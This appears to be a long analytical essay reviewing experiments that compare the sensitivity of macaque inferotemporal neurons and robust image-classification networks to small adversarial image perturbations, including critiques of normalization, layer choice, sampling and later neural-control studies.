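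*Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* examines responses to photographs of objects that happen to look like faces. It finds that face cells respond to individual parts of these objects, even when the parts are not arranged like a face. A model fitted only to images without real or illusory faces could still capture the cells' preference for illusory faces. The features that drive the cells can be as ordinary as the dark holes in a leather belt or the roundness of an egg yolk.

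Local features are not the whole explanation, because the surroundings can also help drive a neuron's response. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* describes recordings from two monkeys that looked at complex natural scenes. Face-selective neurons also responded to places where a face ought to be, such as above a body, even if something else was there.

Feature tuning partly explains how a perturbed picture of a dog can excite a "gauge" site. An attacker only has to add features the site responds to, without making the dog look like a gauge. But tuning does not explain why such faint features are enough, since a neuron could respond to round rims and still need a visible one. The images that Bardon and colleagues evolved could differ from any photograph by any amount, whereas Guo and colleagues found strong responses within a few units of ε from a picture of something else. This sensitivity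 to faint features was not well known before 2022, although feature tuning was.

An IT neuron's preferred features may not be fixed. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) recorded from face patches, small regions of IT cortex rich in face-selective cells, in three macaques. The monkeys saw 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. For each cell, the researchers used the responses to faces to find the direction in a space of image features that raised its firing most, and did the same separately with the responses to objects. They then tracked both directions over time.

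At first the two directions agreed and pointed towards faces, which suits cells that help to detect them. About 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the direction for faces reversed along the main dimensions of that space. The reversal took less than 20 milliseconds. The cells also became sensitive to finer features that help to tell one face from another. In the middle lateral face patch, 62% of the cells clearly reversed their tuning. These changes did not occur for non-face objects.

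The same cell can thus act as something like a face detector for a few dozen milliseconds and then serve a different function. Grace Lindsay, a psychologist at New York University quoted in The Transmitter's *switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate*, thinks neuroscientists should abandon strict definitions of tuning, in which a cell always responds to the same stimuli in the same way.

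The timing matters for the 2022 experiment because Guo and colleagues counted all spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds. If any of their sites lay in a face patch, the count for a face photograph would mix the two phases, covering roughly 30 milliseconds before the switch and 70 after it. A perturbation could then change the total by disturbing the early detection of the face, the later analysis of its details, or the switch itself. Counting the early and late spikes separately could distinguish these possibilities.

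## What the neuron-to-unit comparison can and cannot show

Guo and colleagues conclude from the narrow gap between the IT sites and the robust units that further experiments on the same sites "can only lead to the same result". They argue that better attacks would raise the measured sensitivity of the neurons but not that of the networks. The argument mostly holds for these 21 sites and these two networks. It is harder to extend to IT cortex and robust networks in general, because that depends on whether σ means the same in neurons and units, whether the right layer was chosen to represent IT, which neurons the electrodes reached, and whether ε is a fair measure of image change for both.

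### Two lower bounds

No attack can do more than the worst case, so the values for the networks are lower bounds too. Write $S$ for a true sensitivity and $\hat S$ for the measured one. The argument is then

$$S_{\text{net}}\approx\hat S_{\text{net}}<\hat S_{\text{IT}}\le S_{\text{IT}}$$

The "≈" on the left is an assumption. If the attack underestimated the robust units' true sensitivity, the order could reverse, and because the gap is slight, a small underestimate might be enough.

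The assumption is reasonable because the search on the units was thorough. Besides using many restarts, it began with steps of length ε, shortened them by 10% whenever progress stalled, and repeated this schedule up to four times. A simpler attack also seems to find most of the sensitivity of robust networks. Reznik and colleagues list the accuracy of four robust networks under a 100-step PGD attack and under the stronger AutoAttack, which lowered accuracy by a further 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points. These figures measure the networks' decisions, not the responses of single units, but they make a large undetected sensitivity unlikely.

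The "≤" on the right holds only if nothing inflates the recorded values. Noise could inflate them, but the signed estimator deals with it. Adaptation could too, but in the shuffled sessions the clean and perturbed versions of a photograph were shown 25 minutes apart on average.

The imperfect attack on the neurons therefore does not undermine the claim that robust units are at least as stable as these sites, but it weakens the abstract's claim that the two sensitivities are "comparable in magnitude". A measured value of about 1σ is compatible with a true value of 1.2σ or 3σ.

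*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple linear model to explain why a network can predict neural responses well but still be a poor guide to changing them. Some image features, especially fine detail, vary little across natural photographs. Errors in the weights on these features hardly affect predictions for photographs, so fitting does little to correct them. An attack, however, changes the image in the direction of the fitted weights, including their errors.

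Suppose, for illustration, that a neuron responds to one feature with weight 1, and that this feature has a variance of 1 across photographs. The fitted model gets this weight right but also gives a weight of 1 to ten irrelevant features, each with a variance of 0.0001. These errors add only 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001 to the variance of the prediction, so the model still looks nearly perfect on photographs. But an attack based on the model spreads its budget evenly over all eleven features, so it changes the neuron's response by only 1/√11, or about 30%, of the largest change possible with that budget.

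Guo and colleagues reduced this problem by refitting the model on perturbed images, which vary along the suspect directions. We do not know how much of the problem remained after six days.

The imperfect attack probably also exaggerates the tenfold gap between the neurons and the standard network. The gap may widen further at large ε because a neuron's firing rate is limited, whereas a ResNet unit's output has no upper limit.

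### What one σ measures

Dividing by σ turns spikes per second and network outputs into the same unit only if σ has the same meaning in both. In a network, σ comes entirely from differences between photographs, but in a neural site the variation between repeated showings adds to it. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, describe this variability as substantial in cortex and much smaller in peripheral sensory neurons. If an experimenter averages *n* showings of each photograph and takes the standard deviation across photographs, the result contains both sources:

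$$\sigma_{\text{measured}}^2=\sigma_{\text{photo}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{trial}}^2}{n}$$

Guo and colleagues describe no step that removes trial noise from σ, and they say only that each image was shown at least twice. If a site's responses correlate at 0.5 between repeats, trial noise and differences between photographs contribute equal variance to a single response. Averaging two showings halves the noise variance, so the measured σ is √1.5, or 1.22, times the σ from photographs alone. At a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.47. Gaziv and colleagues computed σ from responses averaged over typically about 40 repeats, so trial noise raises σ by at most 3% at sites that pass their reliability threshold.

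If σ in the 2022 experiment does include trial noise from two showings, the true normalized sensitivity of such sites would be 22% to 47% higher than reported. Correcting for this would widen the gap between the neurons and the robust units, so this flaw, too, biases the comparison against Guo and colleagues' conclusion and does not undermine it. The gap between the neurons and the standard units would shrink from a factor of ten to about seven or eight.

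Still, the choice of scale can determine which system looks more sensitive. In an invented example, an attack changes a neural site's response by 30 spikes per second and a network unit's output by 0.45.

| Scale used as divisor | Value for the site | Value for the unit | Site's score | Unit's score | More sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation across photographs, trial noise included | 40 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.90 | unit |
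| Standard deviation across photographs, trial noise removed | 30 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | site |
| Difference between weakest and strongest response | 120 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | unit |

The attack and the responses are the same in every row, but the ranking flips twice, first when the noise is removed from σ and again when the full range replaces the standard deviation. The second flip happens because the site's range is four standard deviations and the unit's is three. A unit that stays near zero for most photographs and responds strongly to a few would have a much wider range relative to its σ, and normalizing by the range would then make it look less sensitive than the site. Equal values of σ therefore don't imply equal ranges, and we would need the full response distributions to know which way this affects the real comparison.

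One could also argue for keeping trial noise in the measure, or even for using it as the scale. A brain area that receives input from IT cortex during a single glance cannot average over 40 showings. For that area, a shift of ten spikes per second matters if the rate normally varies by five, but hardly matters if it varies by 50. This scale does not work for comparing neurons with network units, because a unit has no trial noise and any change in its activation would be infinitely large. Preble and colleagues found that adding structured noise to the activations of artificial networks generally made them more robust, so trial noise may itself help protect a noisy system. A sensitivity computed from average spike counts does not account for that possibility.

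Two later results offer some reassurance about normalization, but not much. Gaziv and colleagues scaled each recording site by its own range, and their conclusions hardly changed when they also removed the correlations between sites. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) applied the sensitivity measure of Guo and colleagues to networks fitted to human brain scans, and rescaling the responses made no significant difference. But both studies compared responses that already shared a physical unit. Gaziv and colleagues compared neurons with neurons, and McNeal and Ratan Murty compared models that all predicted the same brain responses. McNeal and Ratan Murty even warn against comparing their sensitivities between brain regions, which are surely more alike than a neuron and a ResNet unit.

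### Which layer corresponds to IT

Guo and colleagues attacked network units in the penultimate layer, although their tests had found that another layer matched IT better. To choose the model for attacking the monkey's neurons, they compared layers from networks with different training limits. They measured how similar each layer's pattern of responses was to that in IT, how well a linear mapping from the layer predicted the sites' responses, and how strongly perturbations aimed at the layer affected IT without any mapping. The first two tests used 12,000 photographs. Layer 4.0 of the network trained at ε = 2 scored best on all three.

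The penultimate layer is two blocks further on, and it also differs in kind. Each of its 2,048 units is the average of one feature over all 49 positions of the final grid. Averaging can make a unit look more stable. Suppose we average *k* signals that have the same σ and the same gradient length. Let *r* be the typical correlation between two signals across photographs, and *c* the typical cosine between their gradients. Near a given photograph, the normalized sensitivity of the average, relative to that of a single signal, is

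$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\,c}{1+(k-1)\,r}}$$

If *c* equals *r*, averaging does not change sensitivity. If the positions tend to respond to the same photographs but depend on different pixels, *c* is smaller than *r*. With invented values of *r* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.1, the average over 49 positions is 39% less sensitive than a single position. That reduction could easily exceed the slight difference between the IT sites and the robust units.

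So the layer choice may have favoured the networks, which would count against Guo and colleagues' conclusion. The direction of this effect is uncertain, though. Each position at this depth already depends on much of the image, so the gradients may overlap more than in the example. Layer 4.0 also has two fewer blocks of processing, which could make it more or less stable.

One argument for using the penultimate layer is that engineers usually reuse it for new tasks. Guo and colleagues also found that the best match to IT moves deeper into the network as the training limit grows. For the networks compared with the neurons, which were trained at ε = 3, the closest layer may therefore be somewhat deeper than 4.0. Anyone could settle this question without experiments on monkeys by running the same attack on single positions of layer 4.0 and the two blocks after it.

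Stable units in any layer do not guarantee a correct classification. The robust ResNet-101 that Reznik and colleagues tested classified 71.0% of clean photographs correctly but only 42.2% after AutoAttack. Many small shifts across a layer can add up in the classifier even if no single unit's response changes much.

Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) found in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* that robust networks, which had learned to resist changes to the pixels, remained highly vulnerable to small perturbations applied directly to their inner layers. This doesn't contradict the low sensitivity that Guo and colleagues measured, because they perturbed only the image. But it makes "robust representation" a loose term for what they found. The units' responses change little when the pixels change a little, but a small change in those responses may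 still change the network's decision. Whether the same is true of IT cortex depends on how the rest of the brain uses its activity.

### Twenty-one sites in one monkey

IT cortex has about 10 million neurons, according to Gaziv and colleagues. If each of the 21 sites pooled five cells, the experiment sampled about one neuron in 100,000. Those neurons came from two small patches, one in central IT and one in anterior IT, and none came from posterior IT. They all came from one monkey, so more photographs or repeats would make the estimate for these sites more precise but would not show how much monkeys differ.

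All 21 sites were sensitive, which would be unlikely if robust sites were common. If a fraction *p* of all sites resisted these perturbations, the chance of finding none among 21 independent draws would be (1 − *p*)²¹, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 13%. So resistant sites probably made up less than about 13% of the sites that the same selection would find in the same patches. Neighbouring electrodes may well share tuning, in which case the draws are not independent and the limit is looser.

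The sample is much weaker evidence about the small difference between IT and the robust networks. Guo and colleagues show the averages with their standard deviations but report no significance test of the IT sites against the robust units. With 21 independent sites, the uncertainty of the average (its standard error) is 1/√21, or 22%, of the standard deviation between sites. A difference of less than about half that standard deviation could therefore be chance. It is safer to describe the robust units as "no more sensitive than the recorded sites" than as "more robust".

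The effect of site selection is harder to judge. The 21 sites are presumably the most reliable of nearly 200 channels. Reliable sites might respond strongly to everything, including small perturbations, which would overstate the sensitivity of IT as a whole. But dividing by σ partly compensates for this, because such sites also respond strongly to ordinary photographs.

Recording several cells at once probably has the opposite effect. The formula for averages also applies to sums, since scaling a sum changes its response and its σ equally. Neighbouring cells tend to prefer similar images. If their responses correlate at 0.4 but their gradients have a cosine of only 0.1, a site that pools four cells is 23% less sensitive than each cell alone. These values are also invented, but they illustrate how pooling can hide the sensitivity of single neurons. In that case the bias makes the neurons look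 less sensitive than they are, and the conclusion about robust units still holds.

The experiment may also overestimate how sensitive IT is during normal viewing, which would weaken Guo and colleagues' conclusion. The monkey was awake, so anaesthesia did not distort the responses, but each image lasted only 100 milliseconds and the spike count stopped 70 milliseconds after it disappeared. The experiment would therefore have missed any later correction of errors in IT by signals from other areas.

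Gaziv and colleagues tried longer presentations of about 180 milliseconds, close to the length of a natural fixation, with images in a fixed order that imitated a gaze moving across a scene. The perturbations shifted responses by 2.9σ, nearly as much as the 3.2σ in the usual setting, so the effect probably does not depend on very short flashes. However, they define a site's response by the spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds, so they could have missed a later correction. Comparing early and late spikes in a monkey that has to identify what it sees would be a better test.

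### A pixel norm is not a perceptual distance

Guo and colleagues applied the same ε to monkey and network, which is fair in that both received image changes of equal numerical size. But ε does not weigh pixel changes the way human or monkey vision does. If neighbouring pixels in a photograph typically differ by 0.05, shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel gives an ℓ2 length of about 0.05 × 388, or 19. That is about 19 times the size of the smallest attack in the experiment, yet nobody would notice the shift, and a monkey's eye movements produce bigger ones all the time.

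The measure also fails in the other direction. Guo and colleagues, citing Tramèr and colleagues, note that beyond an ℓ2 length of about 20 an attacker can fool people by pasting another object into the picture. Even a limit that sounds strict does not guarantee that the image still looks the same. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that common attacks strong enough to fool the best robust networks often fool people too. It counts the monkey experiment as support for the view that making networks more human-like will not solve the problem. That reading goes beyond the recordings, which did not measure what the monkey recognised.

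A more specific problem is that the comparison favours the robust networks, because they were trained on the same kind of ℓ2 perturbation used in the test, in overlapping sizes. Monkeys' visual systems have had no such training. This difference could account for all of the networks' small advantage, and the ranking might well be different for changes in lighting, blur or viewpoint.

The choice of attack is defensible given the question Guo and colleagues set out to answer, because engineers hoped that copying the brain would protect networks against this kind of attack. The result counts against that hope if the copy keeps the sensitivity of the recorded neurons. It does not support a general ranking of brains and networks by robustness.

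Viewing size affects how easily a primate can see a perturbation, but a network receives the same 224 × 224 pixels whatever the size. The photographs were 8 degrees wide, so their finest pattern, alternating light and dark pixels, had 14 cycles per degree of visual angle. Primates see contrast best at a few cycles per degree, and they see fine detail well only near the centre of gaze. At three times the width, the pattern would have fewer than five cycles per degree and would be much easier to see, although ε would be unchanged.

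The effect of photograph size on the comparison depends on how fine an attack's patterns are. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* suggests that the visual system resists tiny perturbations partly by not encoding very fine patterns. In a smaller photograph, more of the perturbation is that fine, so the chosen size may have made IT look more robust than it would with larger photographs. The fitted model would have learned some of this insensitivity from the recordings and shifted its attacks towards coarser patterns. Guo and colleagues tested only photographs 8 degrees wide, so the measured sensitivity applies to that size.

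### The title, the criticism and the missing replication

Guo and colleagues softened the title before publication but not the abstract, which is the same in the conference programme and the proceedings. In the discussion, they write that the representations of robust networks "have already exceeded" the biological ones in robustness at the level of single units, which is a stronger claim than either title makes. Gaziv and colleagues, from the same laboratory, still cited the paper under its older title in 2025.

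Lonnqvist and colleagues published their comment in August 2022, weeks after the conference. They called the main experiment illuminating but had doubts about how Guo and colleagues interpreted and phrased the results. The comment appears to be the only published critique devoted to the comparison, and it contains no new recordings.

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the comparison, either in a second monkey or with newer robust networks. In related work from another laboratory, *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found in two macaques that a robust ResNet-50 was a better guide for changing IT responses than a standard one. A conference abstract, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports that an adversarially trained vision transformer, a newer type of network, also works well for this purpose. These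 results support using a robust network to design the attacks, but they don't show whether that network's units are more or less sensitive than the neurons.

Reznik and colleagues tested 21 robust networks, most of them newer than those of 2022, against people's choices rather than neurons. The best of these networks resist attacks on their decisions much better than older ones do, so their units may be more stable too, which would strengthen the original claim. That is a guess, because training for stable decisions does not directly control single units, and the newer networks learned to resist ℓ∞ perturbations instead of ℓ2 ones.

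Researchers could do some of the missing work without recording from more neurons, by attacking the units of these newer networks at several layers and comparing the results with the 2022 curves. The rest requires recording from more animals, with enough repeats to remove the trial noise from σ. For now, the evidence that robust units are at least as stable as IT neurons rests on six days of recording from one monkey.

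## Other IT recordings with images designed by networks

Two laboratories have shown other monkeys images designed with networks to change the responses of IT neurons. Neither repeated the 2022 comparison between neural sites and single network units, so their recordings cannot confirm or overturn that ranking. They do test the other 2022 finding, that small image changes strongly alter IT responses. Some also compare how well different networks guide the design of such images, which helps to judge how good the 2022 attacks were.

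### Human faces that pass for monkey faces

Guo and colleagues measured changes in one site's spike count, regardless of what the monkey saw. In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) tried to change an image's category, both for a group of face-selective sites and for human observers. They altered human faces to look like monkey faces and vice versa, and random noise to look like human faces.

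Two macaques with electrodes in their face patches saw each image for 100 milliseconds. The researchers used the recording sites' responses to clean images to train classifiers to distinguish the two categories, and they correctly classified about 98% of new clean human and monkey faces. An altered image counted as a success if the classifiers put it in the target category.

The image changes were much larger than those of 2022. Yuan and colleagues tested ten sizes of change, with mean squared errors (MSE, the average squared pixel change on the 0–255 scale) from 200 to 800. Their formula counts one value per pixel, which gives ℓ2 lengths of 12 to 25. Guo and colleagues give a range of about 21 to 43, which fits a count of three colour values per pixel, the convention behind every ε so far. By that count, even the smallest change is twice as long as the ε = 10 at which Guo and colleagues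 overturned the sites' category preferences. Spread evenly, the smallest change would shift every colour value by 14 levels and the largest by 28.

Yuan and colleagues chose this range by estimating how large a change would trivially succeed. Replacing a human face with the most similar of 250 monkey faces produces an MSE of about 2,800, so they kept the range well below that. They then compared several ways of changing the photograph within this range. The simplest was to blend it with the most similar picture from the target category, with or without first aligning that picture by shifting and stretching it. Another used CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate pictures of one category into another. A third was an ordinary adversarial attack on 14 standard classification networks.

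The remaining method resembled the 2022 attack. The researchers fitted a standard ResNet-101 to 22 sites in one of the monkeys, using the factorised mapping of Klindt and colleagues and responses to about 1,000 pictures of objects. In the most successful variant, they searched for an image whose predicted responses matched the average pattern for the target category:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\big\lVert\,\hat{\mathbf r}(x+\delta)-\bar{\mathbf r}_{\text{target}}\,\big\rVert_2^2$$

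Here $\hat{\mathbf r}$ is the list of predicted responses at all 22 sites, and $\bar{\mathbf r}_{\text{target}}$ is the list of average recorded responses to, for example, monkey faces. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels kept fine-grained noise out of the image. Unlike Guo and colleagues, they did not refit the model after seeing how the neurons responded.

The human observers were recruited online and chose between two labels, such as "human face" and "monkey face". They saw each image for at least a second (the paper gives both 1 and 1.5 seconds), so the test did not depend on a brief glimpse. The analysis includes only people who labelled more than 95% of the clean images correctly.

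| Attempted change | Best result in IT sites at MSE 800 | Best result in people at MSE 800 | Size that misleads people half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 21% (CycleGAN) | 64% (fitted model) | MSE 750, ℓ2 about 42 |
| Monkey face to human face | 69% (aligned blend) | 77% (aligned blend) | MSE 550, ℓ2 about 36 |
| Noise to human face | 91% (aligned blend) | 94% (plain blend) | MSE 70, ℓ2 about 13 (extrapolated) |

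The 69% in the second row means little, because the classifiers also often labeled blurred, scrambled and noisy monkey faces as "human". They may have failed on images unlike their training set. In the third row, simple blends did best, and a faint face on top of noise looks like a face.

Turning a human face into a monkey face was the hardest and most informative case. In the neurons, the fitted model's images succeeded 19% of the time and plain blends 10%. In people, the fitted model's images succeeded 64% of the time, more than those of any other method, while blurring, scrambling or adding noise misled people at most 14% of the time. Images from a model fitted to 22 sites in one monkey therefore changed what people reported more than they changed the category that classifiers decoded from the monkeys' neurons. One possible reason is that the classifiers used only a few sites, whereas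 people use their whole visual system. The forced choice may also have raised the success rate in people, since someone who saw a strange human face could not answer "strange". The low scores for degraded images suggest that the forced choice was not the main cause.

Images that succeeded with the neurons generally succeeded with people too. Across the most strongly altered images, the correlation between the two was about as high as the disagreement between individual observers allows. At these sizes of alteration, IT activity and perception changed together. The face images therefore do not reproduce the puzzling result of the 2022 experiment, in which perturbations changed the neurons' responses while the pictures still looked the same.

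Yuan and colleagues also attacked the 14 networks. The networks classified half of the human faces as monkey faces at an MSE of 2.1, and half of the monkey faces as human faces at 4.3. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the networks' thresholds were over 100 times lower than those of primates. Because MSE is a squared measure, the gap is smaller in ℓ2 length, where people withstood changes about 19 times larger than the networks did for human faces and 11 times larger for monkey faces. The true ratio is probably smaller still, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, because they could optimise images far more easily for the networks than for primates. The networks were also standard ones, so the comparison does not apply to robust networks.

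The ranking flipped for noise. The attack needed an MSE of 5,310 to make the networks classify noise as a face, while people saw a face at about 70. By this measure, the primate visual system, which easily finds faces in noise, is less robust than the networks. Part of the difference comes from the task, since a network had to rank "human face" above about 1,000 other categories and people had only two options. The attack was also poor, because replacing the noise with a real face would have taken an MSE of only about 1,900. Even that is five times the human threshold in ℓ2 length.

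The paper's first version, *Adversarial images for the primate brain* by Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), reports stronger effects from smaller image changes. Its largest MSE was 100, an ℓ2 length of about 15. Classifiers labeled 32% to 38% of the altered human faces as monkeys in each of three monkeys, although the researchers had fitted the model to only one of them. They also trained two monkeys to sort human and monkey faces on a touchscreen. These monkeys chose "monkey" for 56% and 46% of the most strongly altered human faces, compared with 5% and 6% of the clean ones. The researchers rewarded responses to altered images at random, so the monkeys could not learn a "correct" answer.

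The two versions are hard to reconcile. In the revised one, the corresponding method succeeded in only 19% of cases, with an MSE eight times as large. This may be partly because the revised version used a worse model, whose predictions correlated with the recorded responses at 0.4, compared with 0.70 in the first version. The revised version also has no test of monkeys' choices, so the 56% and 46% should be treated with caution. If they are correct, they would be direct evidence that images designed from IT recordings can change what a monkey reports, which Guo and colleagues did not test.

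This work only weakly supports the claim that IT neurons are sensitive to tiny perturbations. The changes were large enough to see, and simple blending often did as well as the fitted model.

### Moving a population in a chosen direction

Gaziv and colleagues wanted to control neurons precisely, for example to raise one site's activity and leave its neighbours alone. They treated the responses of *n* sites as a point in *n*-dimensional space. Each axis is in units of σ, and a transformation removes the correlations between sites. A perturbation moves the point by a vector Δ, the response to the perturbed image minus the response to the clean one. The experimenter picks the intended direction in advance as a unit vector $\hat u$.

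The target modulation is the part of the movement along the intended direction. The off-target modulation is the length of the rest, divided by the square root of the number of remaining dimensions:

$$M_{\text{target}}=\Delta\cdot\hat u,\qquad M_{\text{off}}=\frac{\lVert\Delta-(\Delta\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

Suppose the goal is to raise activity at only the first of three sites, and a perturbation changes the responses by 3σ, 1σ and −1σ. The target modulation is 3σ. The unwanted changes have a combined length of √2σ, and dividing by √2 gives an off-target modulation of 1σ. If the perturbation on the next image changes the responses by 3σ, −1σ and 1σ, the off-target changes cancel when averaged over the two images. Gaziv and colleagues therefore report precision both for single images and for the average over images. Precision for the average matters if later brain areas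 add up IT activity over several glances.

Their search maximized the predicted target modulation while keeping the predicted off-target modulation below a budget of 0.1σ to 0.5σ. With a budget of zero, the search found no perturbations that worked. The model also predicted that no single pattern added to every photograph would have a consistent effect, so each photograph and direction needed its own perturbation.

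The search did not limit the size of the pixel change and ran for about 5,000 gradient steps. The main text and supplement do not give the ℓ2 length of the resulting perturbations, which Gaziv and colleagues describe only as nearly imperceptible on visual inspection. The measured shifts therefore have no corresponding ε and cannot be compared directly with the 1σ figure from 2022.

The shifts were large. One of the six experiments, on seven sites, aimed to raise the firing rate of one site at a time. The rates of three target sites rose by 5.4σ, 3.8σ and 3.5σ on average across 50 photographs. The first site never exceeded 294 spikes per second for clean photographs but averaged 514 for perturbed ones. The second averaged 252 for perturbed photographs, above its maximum of 223 for clean ones. The third averaged 152, just inside its range for clean photographs. The other sites changed little.

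Four further experiments in three monkeys each used ten sites and directions that combined several sites. The average target modulation was 2.7σ. The ratio of target to off-target modulation was 2.6 to 1 for single images and 4.9 to 1 for the average over images.

These ratios can give too favourable an impression because of the division by √(*n* − 1). With ten sites, an off-target modulation of about 1σ means that the unwanted movement had a total length of about 3σ, slightly more than the intended 2.7σ. The population therefore moved at roughly 50 degrees to the intended direction on a single image, and about 30 degrees on average over images. This is far better than chance, since a random movement would on average be perpendicular to the intended direction, but it is well short of moving the chosen sites and leaving the rest untouched.

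The choice of directions probably also raised the average. In three of the four experiments, Gaziv and colleagues ranked 637 possible directions by how far the model predicted the neurons would move, then tested the top eight and the bottom two. Only the fourth experiment sampled the whole ranking evenly. 2.7σ is therefore a good estimate of the shift achievable in favourable directions, but a typical direction may allow less.

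The model ranked the directions largely correctly but overpredicted the size of the shifts, predicting averages of roughly 4σ to 10σ depending on the direction. The perturbation may point partly in the wrong direction, in which case a better model could move the neurons further. Or the neurons may be less sensitive than the model, even to the best possible perturbation. The measured shift alone does not distinguish between these explanations, so overprediction is weak evidence that better attacks would reveal much greater sensitivity.

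The sixth experiment was the near-natural viewing test with longer presentations. Gaziv and colleagues photographed twelve scenes with a smartphone and cut eight pieces from each. Their target was the logo of their university, MIT, drawn as eleven columns of activity across six sites. For each column, they perturbed the whole sequence to raise the sites' responses in that column's pattern. The logo was recognisable in the recordings averaged over all scenes.

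The method still requires knowing the next image early enough to compute its perturbation, which was possible only because the experimenters chose the sequence. The monkeys also kept their gaze on a fixed point while the images changed.

Of the recordings outside the 2022 paper, these come closest to confirming its claim about neurons. In three monkeys, image changes that people can barely see could shift IT responses by more than half of their natural range. The recordings are not fully independent of the paper, because they come from the same laboratory and use the same layer of the same type of robust network. The missing perturbation sizes would be easy to calculate from the images. Researchers could then make the comparison that the experiment lacks by running the same search on the units of a robust network with the same pixel budget.

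### Which network is the better guide

Guo and colleagues designed their perturbations with a robust network because they assumed that, with a standard one, the allowed pixel change would be wasted on patterns that don't affect neurons. Prince and colleagues tested that assumption in two macaques with electrodes in face patches. They fitted a standard and a robust ResNet-50 to the same sites, using responses to 800 natural photographs. At many sites, the two networks predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well.

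The researchers then used each model to design images meant to drive a neuron's firing to chosen levels. For each of the five most reliable sites, they started from ten photographs and made eleven versions of each, with predicted responses that rose in even steps from below that of the original to above it. They made these versions with feature accentuation, which changes a photograph along the model's gradients to strengthen or weaken the features the model relies on. The monkey saw the images the next day.

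If the model captures the features that drive the neuron, the firing rate should rise with the intended level. In the first monkey, the correlation between intended level and firing rate averaged 0.855 for images from the robust network and 0.470 for images from the standard one. In the second monkey, it averaged 0.711 and 0.308. Squaring the first monkey's averages suggests that the intended level accounts for roughly 73% of the variation in firing with the robust network and 22% with the standard one.

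The two sets of images also looked different. In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe how the robust network strengthened connected outlines such as face-like curves, while the standard network mostly changed textures such as fur.

For a more direct test, the researchers made images for which one network, either the standard or the robust one, predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Wang (2025), in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli*, reports that in both cases the neurons' firing changed in the direction the robust network predicted. Wang concludes that the features the two networks share are enough to predict responses to photographs, and that many of the features unique to the standard network are spurious.

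According to *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, later recordings extended the work from one pair of networks to ten, including adversarially trained ResNets and vision transformers. The recordings came from five macaques and three visual areas, including anterior IT. Most of the ten networks predicted responses to photographs about equally well but produced very different images, and the adversarially trained ones controlled the neurons most consistently. Prince and colleagues published the full study, *Parametric neural control differentiates top neural network models of primate visual cortex*, as a preprint in August 2026. Reznik and colleagues cite it as evidence that robust networks control neurons better than standard ones.

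These results support the method of the 2022 experiment more than its conclusion. The correlation between intended and actual levels measures how reliably a neuron follows the design, but not how large an image change this requires, so even a very insensitive neuron could have a correlation of 0.9 if the images changed enough. The better control does suggest that the robust network's gradients point in directions closer to those of the neurons' gradients, so attacks based on that network should come closer to the worst case.

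This may also help explain the modest neural results of Yuan and colleagues, who used a standard ResNet-101. Their penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels would have removed some of the useless fine detail, though probably not all of it. They also found that models fitted to clean images predicted responses to their altered images poorly, across eight networks and four fitting methods. However, models fitted to one category of clean images did about as badly on another, so altered images were not uniquely difficult.

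### Why good prediction can go with poor control

Wang and colleagues use regression to explain how two models can predict a neuron equally well but differ so much in how well they control it. The invented example with eleven features showed that small errors in a model's weights can misdirect an attack. The mathematics of regression shows where these errors come from and what reduces them.

Suppose a neuron's response is a weighted sum of image features, $w\cdot x$, and the researcher estimates the weights as $\hat w$. Call the variance of photographs along feature direction *i* $\lambda_i$. If the features are uncorrelated, the average squared prediction error on new photographs is

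$$\text{prediction error}=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(\hat w_i-w_i)^2$$

Control depends instead on the cosine of the angle between $\hat w$ and $w$, which does not involve the variances.

The fitting procedure also makes its largest errors where they do the least harm to prediction. In ordinary least-squares regression with *N* photographs and noise variance $s^2$, the expected squared error of a weight is about

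$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat w_i-w_i)^2\big]\approx\frac{s^2}{N\lambda_i}$$

Multiplying this by $\lambda_i$ gives $s^2/N$, so every direction adds the same small amount to the prediction error. But the error in the weight grows without limit as $\lambda_i$ shrinks.

Suppose a neuron depends only on outlines, with a weight of 1, and ignores a certain fine texture. Across photographs, outlines have a variance of 1 and the texture has a variance of 0.0001. If a model is fitted to responses to 800 photographs with a noise variance of 1, its typical error is 0.035 for the outline weight and 3.5 for the texture weight. Its prediction error is only 0.25% of the variance in the neuron's response. Yet an attack based on this model would mostly alter the texture, and would change the neuron's response only about 27% as much as the best attack of the same size.

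Even with 10,000 photographs, the typical error in the texture weight falls only to 1, and the attack achieves 71%. Showing the neuron images with more varied texture is far more efficient. Adding just 100 images whose texture varies as much as outlines normally do would reduce the error to 0.1, and the attack would achieve more than 99%. Guo and colleagues gained the same kind of advantage by refitting nightly.

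Real fitting methods do somewhat better than this example because they penalise large weights. Wang used two such methods, ridge and lasso regression, and the standard network still controlled neurons less precisely than the robust one. A penalty on the weights cannot fix errors inside the network. If a standard network's features mix useful outlines with irrelevant fine detail, any prediction fitted from those features will also depend on that detail. Training has already made a robust network less sensitive to much of it before the fitting begins.

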